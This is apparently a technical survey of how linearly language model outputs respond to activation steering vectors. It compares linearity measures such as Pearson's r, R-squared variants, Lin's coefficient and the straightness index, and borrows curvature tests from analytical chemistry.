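# Measuring how linearly language models respond to steering vectors

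## Steering vectors, response curves and linear probes

A steering vector is a list of numbers added to a language model's internal state while it runs, to strengthen or weaken a feature of the output such as positive sentiment, refusal or sycophancy (agreeing with users whatever the facts). Some papers call it a control vector. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged and usually needs less data than further training. Users can adjust the effect by multiplying the vector by a number, the steering strength, before adding it. Doubling the strength should produce more of the feature, and a negative strength should produce less. Researchers can measure how closely the output follows the steering strength, but the result depends a good deal on how they set up the measurement.

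### Activations, logits and probabilities

The models discussed here are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and look up a vector for each token. Each layer in turn computes an update to each token's vector, partly from the vectors of earlier tokens, and adds it to that vector. The running total is called the residual stream, and its values at one layer and one token are the hidden activations, h. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) uses Llama 2 7B Chat, a Meta model that appears repeatedly in this literature. It has 32 layers, and its h has 4,096 entries.

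After the last layer, the model multiplies h by an output matrix to get one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. If only two answers, A and B, matter, their relative probability depends only on the logit difference m, the logit of A minus the logit of B. A's share of their combined probability is 1/(1 + e^(−m)). This share is 50% when m is 0, 88% when m is 2 and 98% when m is 4, so the first two units of m add 38 percentage points and the next two add 10.

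The logit lens reuses this last step to inspect intermediate layers. It applies the output matrix directly to activations from the middle of the network, skipping the remaining layers, to show which tokens score highest at that point.

### Making the vector and adding it

The simplest way to compute a steering vector is to run the model on two prompts, one expressing the wanted property, such as love, and one expressing its opposite, such as hate, and then subtract the second set of activations from the first. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses this method. A vector from a single pair is noisy because any two prompts differ in more than that property. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) instead average over hundreds of pairs, and their method, contrastive activation addition, has become a common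 choice.

Their pairs are multiple-choice questions with the answer already filled in. Braun gives an example about impatience: would you prefer 10 dollars now, or 100 dollars after a week? One copy of the prompt ends with the letter of the impatient answer, the other with the letter of the patient one. The model processes both. The experimenter records h at the answer letter, at one chosen layer, and subtracts, so that whatever the two prompts have in common tends to cancel. Averaging over N pairs gives the vector:

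v = (1/N) Σᵢ (hᵢ⁺ − hᵢ⁻)

h⁺ comes from the prompt that shows the behaviour and h⁻ from the other prompt in the pair. The average of the differences equals the difference of the averages, so v is the mean impatient activation minus the mean patient activation, and papers often call it the difference of means. The two prompts in a pair have different answer letters, so subtraction does not remove the letter's effect. If the impatient answer were always B, v would partly represent "B rather than A". To avoid this, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, shuffle the letters before extracting the vector.

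Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023), in *Representation Engineering*, also start from paired differences, but they scale each difference to a common length and run principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which a cloud of points varies most. They call the first principal component the reading vector. The analysis ordinarily begins by subtracting the average of the points, so if every difference ran from negative to positive, this step would remove the shift they want to find. Zou and colleagues pair stimuli at random, or flip the sign of every other difference, so that the shift shows up as variation. The component's sign is arbitrary, so they use labelled examples to decide which direction is positive.

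Sparse autoencoders supply directions without contrast pairs. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations as sums of a few directions from a large dictionary. People can often label these directions. For example, *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) cites a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that shifted the text toward the bridge when researchers amplified it.

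Wherever v comes from, applying it takes one addition:

h′ = h + λv

λ is the steering strength, which other papers write as α or τ. The remaining layers then run as usual on h′. Panickssery and colleagues add the steering vector at every token after the user's prompt, while Tan and colleagues add it only at the last token.

λ has no common unit, so the same value may not be comparable across papers. With a raw difference of means, λ = 1 shifts an activation by the average gap between the two classes. A principal component conventionally has length one, so how large the shift at λ = 1 is relative to h depends on the length of h. Panickssery and colleagues rescale their vectors to a common size across behaviours, while *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) makes the shift proportional to the length of h.

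Once λ and v are fixed, plain addition also shifts the activations by the same vector for every input. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this among the method's major limitations. The formula does not adjust for how much of the behaviour the model already shows in a given context, so the same λ can produce quite different levels of the behaviour on two prompts.

### The response curve

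A response curve plots some measure of the output, called the readout, against λ. Tan and colleagues call this a "propensity curve".

In an invented example of a response curve, the readout is the logit difference between the impatient and the patient answer. It is −2.6 at λ = −2, −2.0 at λ = −1, −0.5 with no steering, 1.0 at λ = 1 and 1.4 at λ = 2. Between −1 and 1 the curve is a straight line that rises 1.5 for each unit of strength, and it flattens at both ends.

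An experimenter who had tested strengths only from −1 to 1 would have reported perfect linearity, so the measured linearity depends on the range tested. Tan and colleagues test seven strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5 in steps of 0.5. Panickssery and colleagues tabulate only −1, 0 and 1 for their main behaviours, and they kept the range narrow for free-text generation because larger multipliers made the writing worse.

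The choice of readout matters as much. The five invented values become 0.07, 0.12, 0.38, 0.73 and 0.80 when converted to probabilities, and the two middle steps, which were equal in logits, become 0.26 and 0.35. On a single input the conversion never changes which of two values is larger, as Tan and colleagues note, but it does turn a straight line into a curve. They prefer the logit difference partly because they expect it to be closer to linear in the activations. Free text has no single pair of answer logits to subtract, so experimenters often have another model grade the answers, as Panickssery and colleagues did with GPT-4 and a ten-point scale.

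The effect of a steering vector also depends on the layer where it is added. Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer at strengths of −1 and 1 and found the largest effects at layer 13 and its neighbours in the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13-billion-parameter version. When they added the vector from layer 13 at other layers, the effect dropped steeply around layer 17. Tan and colleagues also swept the layers and chose layer 13 for Llama and layer 21 for a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. The layer with the largest effect is not necessarily the one where the output changes most evenly, and choosing a layer by effect size also risks selecting it on the test data. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) describes a stricter procedure that fixes the direction, layer, position and strength before evaluating any test answers.

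Finally, one can draw a response curve for each input or for the average across inputs. Suppose the logit difference rises by 2 per unit of λ on half the inputs and falls by 1 on the other half. The average is then a straight line with a slope of 0.5, which describes none of the inputs. In several of Tan and colleagues' 40 datasets, steering had the opposite of its intended effect on almost half the inputs, which they call anti-steerable.

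### Linear probes

A linear probe is a classifier that takes a model's activations as input and, unlike steering, doesn't change them. To train one, researchers collect activations with known labels, such as 1 for impatient answers and 0 for patient ones. They then fit a weight vector w and an offset b, commonly by logistic regression, so that w·h + b is positive for activations h in the first group and negative for those in the second.

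A probe must be scored on examples that weren't used to fit it, because a probe with 4,096 weights and a few hundred training activations can almost always classify its training set perfectly, even if the labels are random. Probing accuracy is the share of these held-out examples that the probe classifies correctly. With two classes of equal size, guessing gets 50%. Sadeghi and Becker report a related measure, the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one.

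A linear probe's low score does not prove that the information is missing, because the experimenters may have defined the feature differently from how the model represents it. Lee and colleagues describe an example in a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes trained to distinguish black pieces from white ones were only 62 to 75% accurate, but probes trained to distinguish "my piece" from "your piece" on the same model reached 99%.

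A high probe score doesn't prove that the model uses the feature the probe finds. A probe tests whether one can read a feature from the activations, while steering tests whether changing the activations changes the output. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, give a simple example of how the two results can differ. If the French texts in a training set were mostly about men, a probe for French could score better by also detecting maleness. Adding that probe's direction to the activations may then change the gender along with the language. Zou and colleagues use their reading vectors for both reading and control, but warn that what works for reading may not work for control. Sadeghi and Becker have since tested this directly in three instruction-tuned models and found that, for truthfulness and sentiment, the best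 direction for probing was not the best one for steering.

### The linear representation hypothesis

Researchers expect a straight response curve because of the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that a model stores a concept as a direction in activation space and that distance along this direction represents how strongly the concept is present. If that is right, adding twice as much of the vector adds twice as much of the concept. Park and colleagues distinguish three versions of the idea: that word pairs such as king/queen and man/woman differ along one shared direction, that a linear probe can measure the concept, and that adding a vector can change it without disturbing other concepts. They prove that the three fit together under a suitable choice of geometry. For steering, however, they prove only that the probability of the target concept rises with the amount added, not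 that it rises in proportion. Lee and colleagues also point out that the proofs cover only the final layer, whereas most steering is done in the middle layers. The strong form of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, has counterexamples, such as the days of the week, which language models appear to arrange in a circle. The weak form says only that some features are directions. Steering can still work if only the weak form is true, but success with one behaviour doesn't guarantee success with another.

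### Three meanings of controllability

Papers on steering use words like "control" and "steerable" loosely, without separating three questions: how far the output moves for a given change in λ, whether equal changes in λ produce equal changes in the output, and whether the effect holds from one input to the next. A vector can do well on any one of these and badly on the other two.

Tan and colleagues define steerability as the slope of the straight line that best fits the response curve. The slope measures how far the response moves, so a smooth ramp and a single abrupt jump can have the same slope. Braun also uses the slope as a score, but uses "steerability" to mean effect size and reliability together. Neither definition covers whether the response changes in proportion to the steering strength.

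Panickssery and colleagues say that the multiplier allows "precise control over the degree of the targeted behavior", but their own figures for the 13-billion-parameter model support a weaker claim. These figures are average probabilities over 50 held-out questions. As the multiplier went from −1 to 0 to 1, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) rose from 0.45 to 0.57 to 0.83, so the second step was more than twice the first. Refusal rose from 0.56 to 0.78 to 0.86, so the first step was larger. Both vectors changed the output substantially, but the softmax might have caused the uneven steps, so three probabilities cannot show whether the underlying response was proportional. The sycophancy result is harder to explain this way. It rose from 0.56 to 0.63 and then fell to 0.60, so on at least some of the 50 questions, adding the sycophancy vector made the sycophantic answer less likely.

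## What each linearity measure captures

A response curve from a steering experiment is a list of number pairs, usually between three and a few dozen. There are seven common ways to reduce such a list to one number related to linearity: the least-squares slope, Pearson's correlation, Spearman's rank correlation, two different quantities both called R-squared, Lin's concordance coefficient and the straightness index. Statisticians, chemists and ecologists developed most of them for other purposes, and their values on the same five points can range from near 1 to far below zero.

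The formulas need some notation. An experimenter tests n strengths λ₁, …, λₙ and records the readouts y₁, …, yₙ, with means λ̄ and ȳ. Three sums do most of the work:

Sλλ = Σ(λᵢ − λ̄)²

Syy = Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Sλy = Σ(λᵢ − λ̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)

The running example is a clipped curve. At λ = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2, the readout is −1, −1, 0, 1 and 1, so it equals λ from −1 to 1 and stays constant on either side. For these points, Sλλ = 10, Syy = 4 and Sλy = 6.

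### The least-squares slope

Among all lines a + bλ, the least-squares line has the smallest sum of squared vertical gaps to the points. Its slope and intercept are:

b = Sλy / Sλλ

a = ȳ − bλ̄

The line fitted to the clipped curve has a slope of 0.6, but the curve itself rises by 1 per unit of strength in the middle and is flat at the ends. The fitted slope therefore depends on the range of strengths. It is 1 for strengths from −1 to 1 and drops to 0.33 for whole-number strengths from −4 to 4, because more of the points lie on the flat parts.

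The slope also depends on the units of λ and the readout. Dividing every λ by 100 multiplies the slope by 100, so slopes from two papers are comparable only if both scaled their steering vectors the same way and used the same readout. Adding a constant to every readout doesn't change the slope. Random noise in the readout makes the estimated slope less precise but doesn't change it on average, because the experimenter sets λ exactly.

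### Pearson's correlation

Pearson's correlation removes the units by dividing by the spread of both variables:

r = Sλy / √(Sλλ · Syy)

Pearson's correlation, r, runs from −1 to 1 and equals the slope multiplied by √(Sλλ/Syy). For the clipped curve it is 6/√40, or 0.949. Multiplying λ or the readout by any positive number, or adding a constant to either, does not change r. It measures how tightly the points follow some line, whatever the line's slope and offset. *The Many-to-Many Mapping Between the Concordance Correlation Coefficient...* (Pandit and Schuller, 2019) describes this as precision without accuracy.

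Noise lowers r, but it does so less when the strengths cover a wider range. If the true response is a straight line of slope b, the noise has variance σ² and the strengths have variance V, then r² is roughly b²V/(b²V + σ²). With b = 1 and σ = 1, five evenly spaced strengths give an r of about 0.58 from −1 to 1, 0.82 from −2 to 2, and 0.94 from −4 to 4, even though the model is equally linear and equally noisy in all three cases.

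A clearly curved response can still have an r close to 1. If the readout is λ² at λ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, it rises seven times as much in the last step as in the first, yet r is 0.959. The three refusal probabilities from Panickssery and colleagues in the previous section give an r of 0.966, although the first change in probability is almost three times the second.

With so few strengths, a high r is close to guaranteed. Call the two steps between three evenly spaced strengths d₁ and d₂. Then:

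r² = ¾ (d₁ + d₂)² / (d₁² + d₁d₂ + d₂²)

If neither step is negative, the lowest possible r² is ¾, which occurs when one step is zero. So any response that rises and never reverses has an r of at least 0.866 on a three-point sweep. Testing more strengths lowers this minimum, to 0.61 for seven evenly spaced ones. But a readout that stays at 0 for the first three of seven strengths and at 1 for the other four still reaches 0.866, even though it rises in a single jump.

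### Spearman's rank correlation

Spearman's correlation is Pearson's formula applied to ranks. The smallest readout becomes 1, the next 2, and so on, with tied values sharing their average rank. It measures whether the readout keeps moving in one direction. Ranking also makes one or two extreme values much less influential, since neighbouring ranks differ by only 1, according to teaching slides from ICTP, a physics institute in Trieste.

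Spearman correlation is unaffected by any transformation that preserves order, including a change of units or offset. For the invented response curve in the previous section, it is exactly 1 both before and after conversion to probabilities, while Pearson's r falls from 0.983 to 0.971. Plateaus do lower Spearman correlation, because they create ties. On the clipped curve, the ties at both ends reduce it to 0.949, which happens to equal Pearson's r for that curve. On a real plateau, noise would break the ties at random, so even a trivial amount can reshuffle several ranks.

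If the Spearman correlation is 1 but the Pearson correlation is lower, the behaviour keeps increasing with λ, but not linearly. The Spearman correlation may be more relevant for a user who only needs a larger λ to produce more of the behaviour.

### Fitted R-squared and fixed-line R-squared

Both versions of R-squared start from the same formula, in which fᵢ is the prediction for the i-th readout:

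R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ)² / Syy

The denominator is the squared error from always predicting the mean. An R-squared of 0 therefore means the predictions are no better than the mean, and a negative R-squared means they are worse. The two versions differ in where the predictions come from.

For fitted R-squared, fᵢ = a + bλᵢ is the least-squares line through the same points. Substituting a = ȳ − bλ̄ turns each residual into (yᵢ − ȳ) − b(λᵢ − λ̄). Squaring and summing gives:

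Σ(yᵢ − fᵢ)² = Syy − 2b·Sλy + b²·Sλλ

With b = Sλy/Sλλ, the last two terms combine to −Sλy²/Sλλ. Hence:

R² = 1 − (Syy − Sλy²/Sλλ) / Syy = Sλy² / (Sλλ · Syy) = r²

Fitted R-squared is the square of r, so for a single curve it gives the same information as r without the sign, and a paper that reports both adds nothing by including R-squared. The clipped curve has a fitted R-squared of 0.90. The earlier points about how r responds to units, offset, range, noise and curvature also apply to fitted R-squared.

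Fixed-line R-squared uses a line chosen before looking at the data. The natural choice, if strength and readout are meant to share a scale, is fᵢ = λᵢ. Suppose the response is perfectly proportional, y = bλ, and the strengths are symmetric about zero, so that both means are zero. Each residual is (b − 1)λᵢ and each deviation from the mean is bλᵢ. The sum of λᵢ² cancels:

R² = 1 − (b − 1)² Σλᵢ² / (b² Σλᵢ²) = 1 − ((b − 1)/b)²

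This score is 1 at b = 1, 0.75 at b = 2, 0 at b = 0.5 and −8 at b = 0.25, although r is 1 in all four cases. A response half as strong as intended scores the same as always predicting the mean response, while one twice as strong loses only 0.25. A constant offset c in the readout lowers the score by a further c²/(b²V), where V is the variance of the strengths. With b = 1, an offset of 1 lowers the score to 0.5 for whole-number strengths from −2 to 2, and to 0.85 for those from −4 to 4.

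For responses that are not exactly straight, expanding the square gives a general version. Let k be the standard deviation of the predictions divided by that of the readouts, and d the difference between their means divided by the standard deviation of the readouts. Then:

fixed-line R² = r² − (r − k)² − d²

The first term is the fitted R-squared, the second is a penalty for the wrong slope, and the third is a penalty for the wrong offset. For the clipped curve, with readout = λ as the prediction, the terms are 0.90, 0.40 and 0. Subtracting the two penalties from the fitted R-squared leaves 0.50.

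Readers can't interpret a reported R-squared unless they know which version it is. *Words in Motion* (Taş and Wagner, 2024) lists r, R-squared and straightness for transformers that forecast traffic, and one of its R-squared values is negative where r is 0.991, so that value cannot be r². For a language model, there is seldom reason to expect a logit difference to equal λ, so fixed-line R-squared against the line where the two are equal mostly reflects how the experimenter scaled the vector. Fixed-line R-squared becomes a useful test if the experimenter fits a line on one set of prompts and scores that same line on new ones.

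### Lin's concordance coefficient

Laboratories face a similar problem when two instruments measure the same samples. Two thermometers, one of which always reads five degrees high, have a correlation of 1 and do not agree. Lin (1989), in *A concordance correlation coefficient to evaluate reproducibility*, proposed an index of how closely pairs of readings fall on the 45-degree line through the origin. Applied to a response curve, that line is again readout = λ, and with σ for standard deviations the coefficient is:

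ρc = 2r·σλ·σy / (σλ² + σy² + (λ̄ − ȳ)²)

Pandit and Schuller write ρc as r multiplied by a factor that is 1 only when the two means and the two standard deviations match. The factor never exceeds 1, so ρc cannot be larger than the absolute value of r, as NCSS's *Lin's Concordance Correlation Coefficient* notes. Like r, ρc ranges from −1 to 1.

For y = bλ with strengths symmetric about zero and b positive, the formula reduces to 2b/(1 + b²). That is 0.8 at b = 0.5 and also 0.8 at b = 2. Lin's coefficient treats "half as strong" and "twice as strong" as equally bad, which fixed-line R-squared does not, because swapping the two variables leaves the formula unchanged. It also differs from plain squared error. Pandit and Schuller derive the link between them:

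ρc = 1 / (1 + MSE/(2σλy))

Here MSE is the mean squared gap between readout and λ, and σλy is their covariance. Two curves can have the same squared error but different concordance. For example, lines with slopes of 0.5 and 1.5 both differ from the 45-degree line by half of λ at every point, but ρc is 0.80 for the slope of 0.5 and 0.92 for the slope of 1.5.

On the clipped curve, ρc is 0.857. Noise and curvature lower ρc by lowering r, and an offset lowers it less as the range widens. Like fixed-line R-squared, ρc depends on units, so the 45-degree line has no special meaning unless λ and the readout share a scale.

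### The straightness index

The straightness index comes from the study of animal movement. It is the distance D between the two ends of a path divided by the length L of the path itself:

S = D / L

*Human disturbance, preys and refuge cover shape top predator movements*, a study of wolves, computes this measure from GPS positions taken two hours apart. It divides the straight-line distance between the first and last positions of a day by the total length of the steps between them. A value of 1 means the animal walked in a straight line, and a value near 0 means it wandered a lot and made little progress. Benhamou (2004), in *How to reliably estimate the tortuosity of an animal's path*, recommends the ratio for an animal heading to a goal but not for one searching at random. The definition is worth checking in each paper, because *Quantifying animal movement for caching foragers*, a study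 of cougars, uses the same name for the inverse ratio.

To apply the index to a response curve, one treats the plot as a map and the curve as a track:

D = √((λₙ − λ₁)² + (yₙ − y₁)²)

L = Σ √((λᵢ₊₁ − λᵢ)² + (yᵢ₊₁ − yᵢ)²)

The clipped curve runs from (−2, −1) to (2, 1), so D = √20 = 4.47. Its four segments have lengths 1, √2, √2 and 1, so L = 4.83 and S = 0.926.

The analogy with animal tracks fails because the axes of a response curve have different units. Documentation for radiatR, a software package for animal tracks, describes the index as scale-invariant. This is true of a wolf's track because both axes are in metres, so switching to kilometres shrinks D and L by the same factor. A response curve has steering strength on one axis and a quantity such as logits on the other, and rescaling only one axis changes the index. The table below gives every measure for the clipped curve with λ in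 three different units. The fixed-line and concordance rows compare the readout with λ in its new units.

| Measure | λ divided by 100 | λ as given | λ multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 60 | 0.6 | 0.006 |
| Pearson's r | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Spearman | 0.949 | 0.949 | 0.949 |
| Fitted R-squared | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Fixed-line R-squared | 0.03 | 0.50 | −24,700 |
| Lin's coefficient | 0.03 | 0.857 | 0.012 |
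| Straightness | 0.990 | 0.926 | 0.99999 |

Straightness rises in both directions. The reason is geometric and holds for every monotone curve, meaning one that never reverses. Let X be the total width of the curve and Y its total height. A path that never turns back cannot be longer than X + Y, the length of a route that goes all the way along and then all the way up. The distance between its ends is √(X² + Y²). So:

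√(X² + Y²) / (X + Y) ≤ S ≤ 1

If X is much smaller or much larger than Y, the left side is close to 1, so S must be too. The plot is then so narrow or so flat that any monotone curve looks straight. The left side is smallest when X = Y, where it equals 1/√2, or about 0.707. No monotone response, however abrupt, can have a straightness below that, so a score of 0.9 is weaker evidence of linearity than it would be on a scale that started at 0.

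Rescaling both axes to run from 0 to 1 before measuring makes straightness independent of units, and the clipped curve then scores 0.874. But scores are still not comparable across sweeps with different spacing. Noise lengthens the path at every step, so testing more strengths, which is ordinarily good practice, lowers the score. For example, if a readout rises from 0 to 4 as λ does, with an added error that alternates between +0.5 and −0.5, its straightness is 0.87 when measured in 4 steps, 0.62 in 8 and 0.34 in 16. Pearson's r changes only from 0.945 to 0.926.

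Adding a constant to the readout shifts the whole curve but does not change S. S also has no sign. Because a flat line is straight, a steering vector with no effect has S = 1, while its slope is 0 and its r is undefined.

### Curves that rise and then fall

Steering often works up to a point and then breaks down. If the readout is 0, 1, 2, 1 and 0 at λ = 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4, its mean is 0.8 and the five contributions to Sλy are 1.6, −0.2, 0, 0.2 and −1.6. The contributions on the left of λ = 2 cancel those on the right, so the slope, r and fitted R-squared are all 0. Spearman's correlation is also 0. Yet the readout equals λ exactly between 0 and 2, so steering within that range would give perfect control.

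Straightness (S) depends entirely on the units here. It is 0.707 as given, 0.01 with λ divided by 100, and 0.99995 with λ multiplied by 100. As the λ axis shrinks to zero, S becomes the net change in the readout divided by the total distance it travelled up and down, which measures reversal rather than linearity. As the axis stretches without limit, S approaches 1 regardless of how the readout behaves.

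Other curves can have the same score as this one on any of the seven measures. For example, a vector with a purely random effect would also have an r of 0 on average. Finding the usable half requires a plot or separate fits over several operating ranges.

### Warnings from statistics and chemistry

In 1973 the statistician F. J. Anscombe published four small invented data sets to make the case for plotting data. Cherry reproduces them in *Anscombe's Four Simple Linear Regression Data Sets*. Each has eleven points, and all four have the same fitted line, y = 3 + 0.5x, and the same R-squared, 0.667 (r = 0.816). According to GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, the standard errors, the scatter around the line, and the p-value for the slope are also identical.

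The first set is an ordinary noisy line. The second is a smooth arc with almost no noise. It rises steeply at first, peaks at x = 11 and then falls, roughly as a steering sweep does when large strengths start to damage the output. In the third set, ten points lie almost exactly on a line, and one outlier at x = 13 raises the fitted slope from 0.35 to 0.5. Without the outlier, fitted R-squared is 0.9996. The fourth has ten points at x = 8 and one at x = 19, so a single observation determines the slope. A planned sweep would avoid the fourth arrangement but could produce any of the other three.

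Analytical chemists calibrate an instrument by preparing samples at known, evenly spaced concentrations, measuring the response and fitting a line. A steering sweep has the same design, with λ in place of concentration. For decades chemists quoted r as proof that the line was straight, but their professional bodies now advise against it. The abstract of *Is my calibration linear?* says the practice "is to be discouraged". The Analytical Methods Committee's *Avoiding some common mistakes in straight line regression. Part 1* (2023) repeats the warning, because r and R-squared can be very close to 1 even when the plot is visibly curved.

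Van Loco, Elskens and colleagues (2002) examined calibration curves for cadmium. All had r above 0.997, but formal tests for curvature systematically rejected the straight line. In the middle of the range, concentrations read off the straight line were consistently biased, while those read off a quadratic curve did not differ significantly from the true values.

Lemyre, Chalifoux and colleagues (2022) explain why R-squared is the wrong tool for measuring linearity. It compares the fitted line with a flat line at the mean, so a high value means that λ matters, which is already expected when the steering vector works. It doesn't test whether a curve would describe the response better than a line.

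### Better tests for curvature

The simplest check is to plot the residuals, the gaps between the readouts and the fitted line, against λ. If the line is adequate, their signs should look random. For Anscombe's second set, the residuals form an arch, running −1.90, −0.76, 0.13, 0.76, 1.14, 1.26 and then back down through the same values. For the clipped curve, they are 0.2, −0.4, 0, 0.4 and −0.2. The largest gap is a fifth of the readout's range, even though the curve has an r of 0.949. A runs test formalizes this check by counting how often the sign changes, and GraphPad notes that it distinguishes Anscombe's sets.

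Another approach is to add a squared term and fit y = a + bλ + cλ². If c is indistinguishable from zero, the line may be enough. *Statistics in Analytical Chemistry*, a column series in American Laboratory, kept the straight line for one calibration because the squared term's p-value was 0.84. Mandel's test, taught in the University of Tartu's course on validating chemical methods, compares the residual spread of the line with that of the parabola and needs only one measurement at each level.

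A squared term detects a curve that bends one way, but it can miss a response that flattens at both ends. Such a response bends in opposite directions on the left and right, and over a symmetric range the two bends cancel. On the clipped curve, the best value of c is exactly 0, so a quadratic test would find nothing wrong. A cubic term does detect the flattening, since y = (7/6)λ − (1/6)λ³ passes through all five points. Because a steered model's response is likely to saturate at both ends, the test should include a cubic term from the start. It also needs enough strengths to estimate the noise, which is impossible when fitting a parabola to three points or a cubic to four, because the fit is always perfect.

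The lack-of-fit test assumes no particular shape but requires repeated measurements at each strength. Suppose there are m strengths and N readouts in all. Let ȳⱼ be the mean readout at strength j, nⱼ the number of readouts there and fⱼ the value of the fitted line. The scatter around the line splits into two parts:

SSLF = Σⱼ nⱼ(ȳⱼ − fⱼ)²

SSPE = Σⱼ Σᵢ (yᵢⱼ − ȳⱼ)²

SSLF, the lack of fit, is the distance of the group means from the line. SSPE, the pure error, is the scatter of individual readouts around their own group mean, which no choice of curve could remove. The test statistic is:

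F = [SSLF/(m − 2)] / [SSPE/(N − m)]

If the true response is a line, both brackets estimate the same noise variance and F should be near 1. Penn State's *The Lack of Fit F-test When There Are Replicates* works through an example with eleven observations of the number of new bank accounts at six minimum deposit sizes. The lack-of-fit sum of squares is 13,594 with 4 degrees of freedom, and the pure-error sum of squares is 1,148 with 5, so F is 14.80. The p-value is 0.006, so the test rejects the linear fit.

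When a straight line fails a test of fit, the test doesn't show which curve would fit better. In an example from American Laboratory, a straight line failed with p = 0.0002, the residuals formed a parabola, and a quadratic then passed with p = 0.70. NIST's *How can I test whether any significant terms are missing or misspecified*, from the handbook of the US standards agency, states more generally that no single test gives as much information as a plot of the residuals.

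A response can pass the test without being linear. Suppose the group means at the five strengths are exactly those of the clipped curve and individual readouts scatter around them with a standard deviation of 0.5. With 4 readouts per strength, F is 2.1, below the 5% cut-off of 3.3, so the test does not detect the clipping. With 20, F is 10.7, above the cut-off of 2.7, and it does. With thousands of prompts, the test will reject a line even for curvature too slight to matter, so the size of the largest residual should accompany the p-value.

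The test chemists use for linearity relies on repeated measurements, which are harder to get when steering a model. The logits for a given prompt and strength are the same every time, apart from small numerical effects, so repeating the measurement adds no information. Experimenters have to use different prompts as the repeats, and they usually run the same prompts at every strength. A prompt with a high readout at one strength then tends to have a high readout at the next, which violates the test's assumption of independent errors. A workable substitute is to fit a curve with squared and cubic terms to each prompt's readouts, then test whether the average coefficients of those terms across prompts differ from zero. When the readout comes from free text, sampling several answers per prompt does give real repeats.

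### Averaging over inputs before fitting

Most published response curves are averages over many prompts, and averaging raises r. The lack-of-fit sums show why. Write SSR for the variation that the fitted line explains. If every prompt appears at every strength, then over all individual points:

fitted R² = SSR / (SSR + SSLF + SSPE)

Averaging first replaces each group of readouts by its mean. The pure error vanishes, the other two sums shrink by the same factor, and what is left is:

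fitted R² = SSR / (SSR + SSLF)

Averaging the responses at each strength before fitting removes the pure error, so R-squared can only rise, or stay the same if there was no pure error. This is legitimate when the scatter is measurement noise, and it makes the shape of the curve easier to see, but it also hides any real differences between prompts. In the earlier case, half the inputs have a slope of 2 and the other half a slope of −1. If every input has a response of 0 at zero strength and the strengths are symmetric about zero, the fit over all points has an R-squared of 0.10 and an r of 0.32, while the average curve has an r of 1.

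Averaging can also produce a straight line from prompts whose answers each change abruptly. For example, the model's answer might flip from 0 to 1 just above λ = −2 for one prompt, and just above −1, 0 and 1 for three others. The share of flipped answers at λ = −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 is then 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which is perfectly linear. Each prompt alone has an r of 0.71 or 0.87, and steering gives no gradual control over the answer to any of them. This is a particular risk when the readout is a yes-or-no judgement and the paper plots the percentage of yes answers.

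Pooling all the points without averaging has the opposite fault of understating linearity. If every prompt's response is a straight line with slope 1 but the lines start at different levels, the pooled r can fall well below 1. With two prompts that start at −3 and 3, and strengths from −2 to 2, the pooled fitted R-squared is 0.18.

The slope has neither problem, because the slope of the average curve equals the average of the individual slopes. For r, R-squared and straightness, averaging the curves first can give a different result from averaging the individual values. It is safest to compute these measures for each prompt and report their distributions, along with the share of prompts whose slope has the wrong sign.

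| Measure | Question it answers | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares slope | How far does the readout move per unit of λ? | Same value for a ramp and a jump; depends on units and range |
| Pearson's r | How closely do the points follow some sloping line? | Near 1 for many curved responses; rises with range and with averaging |
| Spearman's correlation | Does the readout keep moving in one direction? | Any bend that does not reverse; unstable on plateaus |
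| Fitted R-squared | How much better is the best line than a flat one? | Identical to r², without the direction |
| Fixed-line R-squared | How well does a line chosen in advance predict the readout? | Mixes curvature with wrong slope and offset; harsher on weak responses than on strong ones |
| Lin's coefficient | Does the readout equal λ? | Meaningless unless λ and the readout share a scale |
| Straightness index | How direct is the plotted path from end to end? | Tends to 1 for any monotone curve when one axis dwarfs the other; falls as noisy sweeps add more strengths; 1 for no effect |

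## When theory predicts a straight-line response

A steering vector added midway through a language model passes through the remaining layers, a final normalisation, the output matrix and usually a softmax before anyone measures its effect. Of these steps, only the output matrix always keeps the response proportional to λ. The analysis is easiest if we start with that matrix, where the algebra is exact, and then add the other steps one at a time.

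### The output matrix

Suppose an experimenter adds the vector after the final normalisation, so that only the output matrix remains. The matrix has one row of numbers per token, and a token's logit is the dot product of its row with h. The logit difference between answers A and B is then m = w·h + c, where w is A's row minus B's row and c is a constant, often zero. Putting h + λv in place of h gives:

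m(λ) = m(0) + λ(w·v)

This is a straight line with slope w·v, which equals |w||v| times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. A vector at right angles to w doesn't change m, however long it is. Only the starting point m(0) depends on the prompt, so v shifts m by the same amount on every prompt. If v is a difference of means, the slope is the average logit difference on the positive prompts minus the average on the negative ones.

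The formula does not include probing accuracy. For example, suppose h has two entries and the output depends only on the first, so w = (1, 0). The two classes differ only in the second entry, by 10 units, with a spread of 1 within each class. A probe separates them almost perfectly, the difference of means is v = (0, 10), and w·v is 0. Steering with v therefore changes the probe's score linearly but has no effect on the model's output.

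Any theory that links probing to steering must therefore relate the probe's direction to the output matrix. Park and colleagues do this for concepts that word pairs can express, such as gender. They assume that, for every pair, the difference between the two words' rows is a positive multiple of the same direction, g. The log-odds of "queen" against "king" are then α(g·h), where α is positive and depends on the pair, so g works as a linear probe.

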